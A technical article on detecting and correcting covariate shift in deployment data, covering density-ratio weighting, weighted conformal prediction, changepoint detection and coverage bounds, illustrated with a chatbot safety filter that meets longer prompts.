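# Detecting Covariate Shift in Deployment Data Before Correcting for It

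## Distribution shift, reweighting and the terms of monitoring

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model that was tested on patients in another country. A chatbot's users may start pasting in whole documents instead of typing single questions. In both cases the model is unchanged, but its error rate was measured on a different population from the one it now serves.

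Retesting on new data would measure the model's error in the new population, but it needs new labels, which means somebody has to establish the right answer for each new case. When only the mix of inputs has changed, the developers can instead estimate the error from the old test cases by giving more weight to those that have become more common and less to those that have become rarer. To do this, they have to know that the mix has changed, and how.

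The source data are the labeled examples on which developers trained, tested or calibrated a model. They also serve as the reference against which a monitor compares new inputs. The target data are the inputs the model receives in deployment, usually without labels, so a drop in accuracy can go unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes this problem in classifiers that screen a chatbot's traffic for harmful content. A classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal, since labels rarely arrive in real time, and a periodic offline check may find the problem only after days or weeks.

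### A filter that meets longer prompts

A safety filter that labels chatbot prompts as harmful or harmless might mislabel 2% of short prompts and 20% of long ones. In its source data, 90% of prompts are short and 10% are long, so its developers measured an error of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. After launch, usage changes until half of all prompts are long. The error is now 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, almost three times what the developers measured, although the filter labels any given prompt exactly as it did before.

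These numbers are made up, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe case of the same problem at Google DeepMind. The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained no very long prompts. An attention probe, which is an established design, missed 9.98% of the attacks in short prompts and 87.88% of those in long ones. A simpler linear probe missed 13.69% and 99.13%. Longer prompts do not hurt every classifier. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to do the same job, missed 8.58% of the attacks in short prompts and 6.06% of those in long ones.

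### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct outcome: here, the prompt and whether it really is harmful. Their joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the kinds of shift:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with introducing the concept in 2000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. Dark images become common, but a pedestrian in a dark image is still a pedestrian. The filter has the same kind of problem, since the harmfulness of a given prompt hasn't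 changed.

Label shift swaps the roles of X and Y, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals with different rates of a disease whose symptoms are identical in both. A patient with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease in the hospital where it is more common, so P(Y|X) generally changes too, but only by the amount that the change in P(Y) implies.

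Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself with no such simple explanation. The same healthcare paper gives the example of revised treatment protocols, after which patients with unchanged features have different outcomes. For the filter, an example would be a new company policy that forbids a topic the old one allowed, even if the wording of the prompts stays the same.

Real shifts can mix these types, and a deployer often cannot identify the type from unlabelled data. Suppose that harmful prompts tend to be long. A rise in the share of long prompts might then mean that ordinary users have begun to paste in documents (covariate shift), or that a larger share of the traffic is harmful (label shift). Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, the deployer cannot distinguish these explanations from the data alone and has to choose between them using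 knowledge of how the data arise.

### Reweighting the source data

Under covariate shift there is an exact link between source and target averages. Define the density ratio w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x), which measures how much more common input x is in the target data than in the source data. Let the loss be any score for a single prediction, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so that the average loss is the error rate. Then

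E_target[loss] = E_source[w(X) · loss].

For the proof, let r(x) be the expected loss on input x. Because the model and P(Y|X) are both unchanged, r(x) is the same in source and target, and

E_target[loss] = Σ P_target(x) · r(x)

= Σ P_source(x) · [P_target(x) / P_source(x)] · r(x) = E_source[w(X) · loss],

where the sums run over all inputs x (for continuous inputs, integrals replace them). Importance weighting is the practical use of this identity: multiply each source example's loss by its density ratio, then average.

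The proof holds only under two conditions. The first line requires r(x) to be the same in the source and target data, which is not true under concept shift. The second line divides by P_source(x), so the source data must contain every sort of input that occurs in the target data.

For the filter the calculation needs only two weights.

| Prompts | Error rate | Share of source data | Share of target data | Density ratio |
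|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Long | 20% | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The weighted source average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 1% + 10% = 11%. The developers recover the true error in deployment without labelling any new prompts. They do need to know the 50/50 split or, more generally, to estimate w from unlabelled target inputs. They also assume that the long prompts in deployment resemble the long prompts in the source data. If the old ones were essays and the new ones are computer code, the 20% may not carry over, and the developers can't detect this from a weight that depends only on length.

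Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, writes that under label shift the weights depend on the outcome instead of the input. Choi adds that when P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, no general invariant remains, and a correction needs further assumptions about the structure of the change.

### Conformal prediction and coverage

The same weights can also repair the guarantee of conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's output into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes its common "split" form, which uses a score that is high when the model indicates that a label fits an input badly. The user computes the score of the true label for each of n held-out source examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest,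 and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 examples, that is the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, is at least 90% on average, however poor the model, provided that the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A poor model meets this guarantee by producing large sets, which may be of little use. For example, a filter that returns both "harmful" and "harmless" includes the true label but does not classify the input.

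Because the coverage guarantee is an average over a population, it fails when the population changes. If long prompts have higher scores and are rare among the held-out examples, the threshold will be too low for a stream in which they are common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect on a data set of noise from aircraft wings, where the outcome is a number and the prediction set is an interval. After they shifted the inputs artificially, intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered 82.2%. Weighting the held-out scores by the density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. They knew the true ratio, which a deployer does not, because they had created the shift themselves.

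### How a distribution moves over time

Target inputs arrive one after another, and how the distribution changes over time affects how soon the shift can be detected. Most of the theory assumes a changepoint, a moment at which the distribution jumps from one stable state to another. In Cobb and Van Looveren's *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2022), observations before an unknown time τ come from a distribution p, and those from τ onwards come from a different distribution q. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites equipment failures and the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on consumer behaviour as examples of such jumps.

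Gradual drift is change in small steps over many observations. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), some authors call continuous change "incremental drift" and reserve "gradual drift" for a period in which the old state phases out as the new one takes over, while others treat continuous change as one type of gradual drift.

The length of prompts to language models is a real example of a shifting input, although the evidence differs between platforms. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and found that the average prompt grew roughly fourfold, from around 1,500 tokens (word fragments) to over 6,000, mainly because of programming. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to another platform between April 2025 and April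 2026 and found that the median prompt length stayed broadly stable. These findings are compatible because the platforms have different users, and because a growing minority of very long prompts can raise an average while hardly changing a median. Even on the second platform, newer groups of users typically sent longer prompts than earlier groups had, a change not visible in the overall median.

In recurring drift, the distribution changes and then changes back. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that identifies skin lesions in a clinic where patients' ages vary with the time of day. The model was trained on patients of all ages and handles this variation well, but a monitor that compares the last hour's patients with all of the source data will still detect a difference, and will detect it again the next day. Nixon and colleagues found strong daily and weekly cycles in the volume of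 requests. A cycle in volume alone is not drift, but the distribution also shifts if people who write on weekday afternoons send different prompts from those who write at night.

### Alarms, delays and run lengths

A monitor reads the stream and raises an alarm at some time T. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, define T as a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop at observation n may depend only on the first n observations. An alarm before any change is a false alarm. If the change occurs at time τ and the alarm comes after it, the detection delay is T − τ, the number of observations in between. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Some authors prefer its reciprocal, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) calls the false alarm rate.

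Average run length is measured in observations, not days. If a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 examines every prompt and restarts after each alarm, a filter that reads a million prompts a day will produce about a thousand false alarms daily. Run lengths also vary widely around the average. If a false alarm is equally likely at every observation, the chance of at least one within the first 1,000 is about 63%.

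A longer run length, meaning more time between false alarms, increases the detection delay because the monitor has to wait for stronger evidence. Halme and Koivunen simulated a stream of noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean jumps from 0 to 0.5. For two standard detection algorithms, the worst-case average delay grew by 8 observations for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer added only about 18 observations. This is a favorable tradeoff, but the result applies to an abrupt change between two known distributions.

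### What a deployer has to find out

Whoever runs the filter needs to determine whether the inputs have changed, whether the change matters, and whether they can correct for it.

A deployer can in principle answer the first of these using unlabelled prompts. In the example, counting the long prompts would be enough, though deployers seldom know beforehand that they should look at length.

Whether a change in the inputs matters also depends on the model. If the filter had erred on 2% of prompts of either length, the same move to 50/50 would have left its error at 2%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, shows that input monitoring can be a poor guide to accuracy. The study's input-monitoring detector picked up label shifts that barely changed accuracy. Under concept shifts that severely reduced accuracy without changing the inputs, it raised alarms no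 more often than when nothing had changed.

A deployer who has estimated w does not yet know whether the estimate is safe to use for correction. Choi points out that it may be noisy, and that a correction that worked in an earlier deployment may fail as the population drifts further. Even perfect weights, applied to old test results, change only the estimate of the error, from 3.8% to 11%. The filter still misclassifies 11% of its prompts until its developers retrain it with more weight on long prompts or send those prompts to a better classifier.

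## What a reweighting method must know about the shift

The running example supplied the 50/50 split that gave the developers their weights of 0.56 and 5. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. To do so, they must know which inputs belong to the target population and when that population appeared. They also assume that the source data contain inputs similar to the target population's, that P(Y|X) has not changed, and that the features used to estimate the weights include the ones that matter.

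### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

When inputs fall into a few categories, the weights can be estimated by counting how often each category appears. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with apps, for a safeguard that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action on a phone. It weights each app by its share of recent unlabelled deployment data divided by its share of the calibration data, with a cap and a floor to prevent extreme weights. Counting doesn't work for whole prompts, because almost every prompt is unique.

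They can instead train a classifier to guess which sample an input came from. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes pooling the two samples, labeling source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, training a classifier that outputs probabilities, and converting these into a density ratio. The labels record only an input's origin, so nobody has to judge whether a prompt is harmful.

The conversion follows from how often an input x turns up in the pool. With n_source source inputs and n_target target inputs, x appears in proportion to n_source · P_source(x) from one sample and n_target · P_target(x) from the other. The odds that x came from the target are therefore

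P(target|x) / P(source|x) = (n_target / n_source) · w(x),

and solving for the density ratio gives

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) · P(target|x) / P(source|x).

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* applies this formula to the internal features of a neural network. The factor in front corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose the filter's developers have 1,000 source prompts, of which 900 are short and 100 long, and 200 deployment prompts, 100 of each. The odds that a long prompt from the pool came from deployment are 1, and multiplying by 1,000/200 gives the correct weight of 5. For a short prompt, the odds are 100 to 900, so the weight is 0.556.

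Without the factor, the weights would be 1 and 0.111, and the weighted average error would be 2.2% instead of 11%. Dividing by the sum of the weights also solves this problem, because any constant factor cancels. Tibshirani and colleagues note that this is why their weighted form of conformal prediction needs the density ratio only up to a constant.

The classifier will use any difference between the samples, and Choi warns that this may include irrelevant artifacts. If the developers stripped trailing spaces from most of their source prompts but not from the deployment logs, the classifier could separate the samples by spaces alone, and the largest weights would go to the few source prompts that still end in a space. The target sample also has to represent the traffic the filter will serve. If it comes from one large customer, the weights will be good for that customer but may be bad for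 everyone else.

Even correct weights reduce precision. In the example, the weights of the 1,000 source prompts add up to 900 × 0.556 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, and their squares add up to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360. Tibshirani and colleagues call this formula a popular heuristic, and here it slightly overstates the precision because the long prompts have both the largest weights and the most variable results. The corrected error of 11% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, whereas 360 newly labelled deployment prompts would give 1.6.

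### When the target sample begins

Suppose the switch to longer prompts happened at noon, and the developers estimate their weights from the whole day's traffic. Half of that traffic has the old 90/10 mix and half has the new 50/50 mix, so they measure 70/30.

| Window used as the target sample | Estimated mix (short/long) | Weights (short, long) | Corrected error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
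| Entirely before the change | 90/10 | 1, 1 | 3.8% | 1,000 |
| Half before, half after | 70/30 | 0.778, 3 | 7.4% | 692 |
| Entirely after the change | 50/50 | 0.556, 5 | 11% | 360 |

More generally, if a fraction a of the window comes after the change, the estimated ratio is (1 − a) + a · w(x), and the corrected error is (1 − a) × 3.8% + a × 11%. The developers in the middle row followed the procedure correctly but estimated an error of 7.4%, when the filter is now wrong 11% of the time. Their result looks like a successful correction because it moved in the expected direction and the weights still average 1. The effective sample size, which developers might use to check their weights, is almost twice as large as it is with the correct weights.

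Starting the window later excludes the old prompts but leaves fewer new ones. With only 20 prompts from after the change, the estimated share of long prompts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which moves the corrected error by 2 points in either direction. Developers who know when the change happened can start the window at that point, which excludes the old prompts and keeps all the new ones.

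In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the start date as a key question for any method that adapts while a model is running. Their system runs a separate monitor on the inputs alone and begins to estimate weights when that monitor's evidence passes a threshold. The system leaves any new inputs that arrived before then, with their labels, in the calibration data, which is a less damaging mistake than mixing old inputs into the target sample. If 200 new prompts, half of them long, join the filter's 1,000 source prompts, the pool contains 1,000 short and 200 long prompts. The weights computed against this pool are 0.6 for short prompts and 3 for long ones, and the corrected error is still 11%. This works only if the new prompts in the pool have labels, which deployed safety filters seldom receive.

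### Inputs that the source data lack

Reweighting cannot supply examples that are missing from the source data. If 45% of the new prompts are short, 45% are long, and 10% are in a language absent from the source data, on which the filter errs half the time, the true error is 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 14.9%. Even if the source-target classifier recognises the new language perfectly, there are no source prompts in that language to weight. The correct ratios for the remaining prompts average only 0.9 over the source data, a sign that a tenth of the target is missing. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this sign, because the weights then average 1, and gives an error estimate of 11%.

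Inputs that are rare in the source data cause a different problem, because a few examples then get very large weights. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights with random forest classifiers, the estimated probability of belonging to the target was exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. That implies an infinite weight, so they restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

The largest weight is still a poor guide to how much reweighting reduces the effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the source data and 1% of the target data. Its members have a weight of about 21, four times the largest weight in the filter example, yet the source average of w² is only 1.2, compared with 2.78 for the filter. The effective sample size is roughly the number of examples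 divided by this average, which gives 83% of the number of examples in the subgroup problem and 36% in the filter example.

The average of w² equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the error of the weighted score distribution used in conformal prediction shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, exactly when this divergence is finite. If the divergence is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly as source data is added, and the usual error margins are too narrow.

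### Features that the weights leave out

The weights depend only on inputs, so they cannot reflect a change in P(Y|X). If a new policy raises the filter's error on long prompts from 20% to 30%, the weighted estimate stays at 11% while the true error becomes 16%.

Leaving out a feature can have the same effect even when P(Y|X) is stable for the full input. Suppose the source data contain 8% essays, on which the filter errs 15% of the time, and 2% long pieces of code, on which it errs 40% of the time. Together these make up the same 10% of long prompts with a 20% error rate as before. After the shift, essays make up 10% of the traffic and code 40%. The filter's error rate on each kind of prompt stays the same, but its error rate on long prompts as a group rises to 35%. Weights based on length still give an estimated overall error of 11%, while the true error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% + 0.4 ×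 40% = 18.5%.

The missing 7.5 points equal the average, over all source examples, of the product of two differences. The first is the example's full weight minus its length-only weight, and the second is its expected error minus the average error for its length. For essays the differences are 1.25 − 5 = −3.75 and 15% − 20% = −5 points, and for code they are 20 − 5 = 15 and 40% − 20% = 20 points. The average is therefore 0.08 × 18.75 + 0.02 × 300 = 7.5 points. An omitted feature causes bias only if it has shifted and also affects the error. If the filter had the same error rate on code as on essays, weighting by length alone would have been enough.

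Developers who weight text through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, face this problem whenever the embedding drops something relevant. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, from information that is in the text but lost in the representation. They derive a limit on the resulting bias:

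bias ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

Here σ measures how poorly the representation predicts the model's loss, and ν² is the source average of the squared weights. Developers can estimate both from their data. C_Y and C_D measure how much the omitted information would add to the prediction of the loss and to the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two additions are related. Developers cannot compute these three without the missing information. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values for them by removing known features and measuring the effect.

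Lin and colleagues tested the problem on mathematics questions. They used the language model GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate its performance on MATH-Perturb, which contains two sets of altered versions. One set changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning a problem requires. The estimate combined weighting with a second model that predicts the loss, a "doubly robust" design that is correct if either part is correct. It was still too optimistic on both sets, and more so where the reasoning had changed. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training but not MATH-Perturb, so part of the omitted information may be whether the model had memorised a problem, which cannot be determined from the problem's text.

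For most of the representations tested, ν² on the problems with changed reasoning was close to 1, its value when there is no shift. Weights like these give an effective sample size nearly as large as the full sample. GPT-4.1's own representation produced a much larger ν² and was least affected by the omitted variables. Low variance is no evidence that the weights are right, because leaving out features can never raise the average squared weight, since a coarse weight is an average of finer ones. In the essay-and-code example, the length-only weights give an effective sample size of 360, while the correct weights give about 119.

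A richer representation reduces this bias, but in a high-dimensional embedding the classifier may separate the two samples so well that almost all the weight falls on a few examples. Tibshirani and colleagues describe an alternative for when the cause of the shift is known. Suppose a population's ancestry has changed, and ancestry affects genetic measurements, which in turn affect life expectancy. The ratio for all the genetic data then reduces to the ratio for ancestry, which is far easier to estimate.

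### Weighting when nothing has shifted

If the target mix equals the source mix, every true weight is 1 and the ordinary error estimate is already unbiased, but estimated weights will differ from 1 by chance. Suppose the filter's traffic is still 90/10 and the developers estimate its mix from 200 deployment prompts. The share of long prompts in that sample will typically differ from 10% by about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled source prompts, weighting raises the standard error of the error estimate from 0.60 to 0.69 percentage points without reducing bias.

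A classifier with more features can turn more chance differences between the training and deployment data into weights. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on their aircraft-wing data without any shift. Weights from logistic regression, a simple classifier, gave almost the same results as no weights. Weights from random forests varied more, and the coverage and lengths of the prediction intervals became slightly more scattered.

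Estimated weights can also reduce variance. If the developers measure the mix from 100,000 deployment prompts, the standard error falls to 0.58 points, slightly lower than without weights. The source sample may by chance contain 9% or 11% long prompts, and the estimated weights correct for this, while true weights of 1 do not. Pournaderi proves a related result for conformal prediction: when the data used to fit the ratio include the calibration inputs, the variance can be lower than with the true ratio. In the filter example, the reduction is tiny and requires more deployment prompts than source prompts.

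### When a model can be trained without weights

Developers can also apply the weights to the training loss when they retrain a model. The benefit depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true P(Y|X). Suppose the model fits a straight line. If the true relation is also a straight line, data from one part of it can identify the whole line. But if the true relation is curved, the best straight line depends on where the inputs lie, so a line fitted to the source data may fit the target data badly.

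*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, ordinary maximum likelihood on source data alone is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. This result doesn't require a bound on the density ratio. With n source examples, the model's excess loss on the target is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T measure how much information source and target inputs carry about the parameters. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. A shift increases the trace, and therefore the loss, when predictions on the target depend on parameters that the source data reveal poorly, and no weighting scheme can improve on this rate.

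Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted method loses this optimality, and that the weighted one is optimal in certain cases, provided the density ratio is bounded. They argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, but Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, stress that misspecification does occur in practice. Flexibility alone does not guarantee that unweighted training is optimal, since Ge and colleagues themselves cite a proof that it is suboptimal for a flexible family of kernel methods. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, use the data to choose how strongly to weight, and prove that their method ends up close to the unweighted fit when a linear model is correctly specified.

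These results concern training. Old test results still need weights because even a perfectly trained filter makes more mistakes on ambiguous prompts than on clear ones, so its error rises when ambiguous prompts become more common. Choi's summary of corrections for covariate shift therefore lists weighted calibration as the main correction and weighted fitting as optional.

### Weighted conformal prediction

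Tibshirani and colleagues correct the conformal threshold by changing how much each held-out source example counts. For a new input x, held-out example i receives the share

w(X_i) / [w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)].

The method assigns the new input's share, which has w(x) as its numerator, to a score of infinity because the input's true label is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative share reaches 90%.

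This works because the weights match each case's chance of being the new one when the new case is shuffled together with the held-out examples. Without a shift, all n + 1 cases are equally likely to be the new one, and the ordinary guarantee follows from this symmetry. Under covariate shift, each case's chance is proportional to its density ratio. In the filter's pool, a given long prompt is nine times as likely to be the new one as a given short prompt, since 5/0.556 = 9. The new case's score therefore behaves like a random draw from the weighted list, and it falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time.

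If a new input is so unlike the source data that it accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every label. Such a set is useless for screening, but it does not give false confidence. For the filter, whose 1,000 held-out weights add up to about 1,000, the threshold becomes infinite when w(x) is above roughly 111.

The proof uses the true density ratio. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio instead, average coverage on the shifted aircraft-wing data was still 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests, though the random-forest intervals varied more and were sometimes much longer. The test was favourable because the data had only five input features and the researchers had created the shift in exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

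According to a result by Lei and Candès that Pournaderi cites, wrong weights can reduce coverage by at most half the source average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|, where ŵ is the estimated ratio and w is the true one. For the window that straddles the change, the bound is ½ × (0.9 × 0.222 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.2, so a nominal 90% guarantee falls to 70%. The actual loss may be smaller. Suppose that, with the developers' threshold, the prediction sets miss the true label for 1% of short prompts and 31% of long ones. Under the estimated 70/30 mix, the miss rate is 10%, as intended. Under the real 50/50 mix it is 16%, so the sets cover 84% of cases.

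Even with correct weights, the deployed filter's coverage can differ from 90%, because 90% is an average over the held-out samples the developers might have drawn, and they set the threshold using only one. Pournaderi proves that, for some score distributions, any rule for setting the threshold misses the intended coverage by on the order of √(E_source[w²] × 0.9 × 0.1 / n). With 1,000 held-out prompts, this is about 1.6 percentage points for the shifted filter and 0.9 without a shift.

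In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) warn that weighted conformal prediction can fail dramatically when the ratio is unbounded or must be learned from data. They cap the ratio and compensate by aiming for slightly more coverage than desired. A cap limits the damage from extreme weights but does not correct a wrong start date or restore a missing feature.

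Prinster and colleagues observe that researchers have done little to test whether estimated ratios are accurate enough in practice. Their monitor tests two assumptions together, that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the estimated ratio is correct. It compares the score of each newly labelled case with the weighted calibration scores. If the new scores consistently depart from the calibration scores, at least one assumption has failed.

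## What happens when a shift is present but assumed absent

Developers who don't know that their inputs have changed keep averaging their old test results with equal weights, which amounts to setting every density ratio to 1. The resulting error in their performance estimate depends on both the true ratios and the model.

### The error of the uncorrected estimate

Under covariate shift, the target loss equals the weighted source loss. Subtracting the ordinary source loss from both sides gives

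E_target[loss] − E_source[loss] = E_source[w(X) · loss] − E_source[loss] = E_source[(w(X) − 1) · loss].

The density ratios average 1 over the source data, provided that the source data contain every sort of input found in the target. So w(X) − 1 is each weight's distance from the average weight, and the right-hand side is a covariance:

E_target[loss] − E_source[loss] = Cov_source(w(X), loss).

A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Here it is positive when the inputs that became more common have above-average losses and negative when they have below-average losses. For the safety filter, the source error is 3.8% and the calculation has two rows.

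| Prompts | Share of source data | Weight minus 1 | Error minus 3.8% | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | −0.444 | −1.8 points | 0.72 points |
| Long | 10% | 4 | 16.2 points | 6.48 points |

The products add up to 7.2 points, the difference between the measured 3.8% and the true 11%. Short prompts also contribute to the increase, because they are easier than average and have become rarer.

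A covariance also equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weights is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, or 1.33 for the filter, and the error rate has a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the source prompts. Their product is again 7.2 points, because with only two groups the correlation is either 1 or −1. With more varied inputs, the correlation can fall anywhere between those values. The size of the shift therefore limits how much the error rate can change, and the correlation determines how much it does change and whether it rises or falls.

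### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

When the inputs fall into two groups, the covariance equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' error rates. For the filter, that is 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 points. If the filter had equal error rates on both lengths, the product would be zero and the same large shift would be harmless.

Suppose a template for disguising requests appears in 0.1% of the source prompts and 5% of the target prompts, and the filter misclassifies 90% of the prompts that use it. This shift changes less than 5% of the traffic, about an eighth as much as the move to longer prompts, but it raises the filter's error rate from 3.8% to 8%.

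The range is similar on real data. The 14 shifts in *When to Trust a PFN* had effects on accuracy ranging from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5. The gain occurred on Adult, a data set for predicting people's incomes, where 12 of the 15 existing detectors in the comparison raised an alarm essentially every time. Such alarms can be unhelpful because, by a lemma in the study, the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves onto or off the inputs that the model gets wrong. The lemma is the covariance formula with a loss of 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. A detector can therefore raise an alarm over movement among correctly classified inputs, which has no effect on accuracy.

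Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, derives a related result for inputs that move continuously while the model stays fixed. Let Ẋ be the velocity of the inputs and J(X) the slope of the model's score in each direction. The product J(X)Ẋ is then the speed at which the score changes. Landers bounds how much the model's expected loss r varies over a deployment of length T:

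Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫ E‖J(X)Ẋ‖² dt,

where the integral runs over the deployment and β limits how strongly a change in the score can affect the loss. Fast drift in a direction where the score is flat does little harm, while slow drift in a steep direction can add up. The bound needs an extra term if the inputs drift towards cases that are ambiguous in themselves, since a flat score doesn't make those any easier.

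Landers tested the idea on ten chronological batches of readings from a gas-sensor array with 128 features. Before deployment, Landers estimated four directions in which the readings were likely to drift and trained the model to be less sensitive along them. This worked better than reducing its sensitivity along any of ten randomly chosen sets of four directions. The result supports the view that a drift's direction matters as well as its size.

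Some shifts raise a model's error because people send it more of the inputs it gets wrong. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) treats the density ratio as a function of the model, because people adapt to the model's decisions. Attackers who discover that a filter misses long prompts will write more of them, so long prompts will have both a higher density ratio and a higher loss. If attacks then make up a larger share of long prompts than before, P(Y|X) changes as well, and the covariance formula no longer gives the whole increase in error.

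### How much coverage a shift can cost

In conformal prediction, a set that misses the true label counts as a loss of 1, so the covariance formula also gives the lost coverage for any fixed threshold. Suppose the developers set the threshold on the old 90/10 mix of short and long prompts, and the sets miss the true label for 6% of short prompts and 46% of long ones, or 10% overall, as intended. At 50/50, the sets miss 26%, and coverage falls from 90% to 74%.

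This calculation requires the miss rate for each group. Without those rates, developers can still put an upper bound on the loss using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the filter, the event "the prompt is long" has probability 10% in the source and 50% in the target, and no other event differs by more, so the distance is 0.4.

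Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof that coverage cannot change by more than the total variation distance between source and target. For any threshold, coverage is the probability that the true label's score is at or below it, and the total variation distance is by definition the most that any event's probability can differ between the two distributions. The filter's coverage therefore cannot fall below 50%.

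Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound for calibration cases that may each come from a different distribution. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new case and case i swapped, and let R replace every case by its score. Then

lost coverage ≤ [d(R(Z), R(Z¹)) + … + d(R(Z), R(Zⁿ))] / (n + 1),

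where d is the total variation distance. If the cases are independent, each term is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. For the filter with only old calibration data, this gives about 0.64, which is weaker than the simple bound of 0.4. Its advantage is that it also applies to calibration sets that mix old and new data, and that independent cases from after the change add nothing to the sum. It holds for concept shift too.

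Both bounds are often loose, partly because they allow for the worst case. The filter in the example above loses 16 points. It would lose the full 40 only if its sets covered every short prompt and no long ones.

The possible loss of coverage also depends on the target level. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) objects that total variation doesn't show how the coverage loss changes at a given level. If the developers had aimed for 99% coverage, the simple bound would still allow a loss of 40 points. But no prompt has a density ratio above 5, so a miss rate of 1% in the source can become at most 5% in the target, a loss of 4 points.

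Distances between raw inputs also include differences that the model ignores. If every deployment prompt ends in a space and no source prompt does, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless, but coverage stays the same if the filter ignores spaces. Barber and colleagues state their bound in terms of scores for this reason. In their example of a time series where each input depends on the one before, swapping two cases noticeably changes the distribution of the raw data, however long the series, but the effect on the errors of a least-squares fit shrinks towards zero as the series grows.

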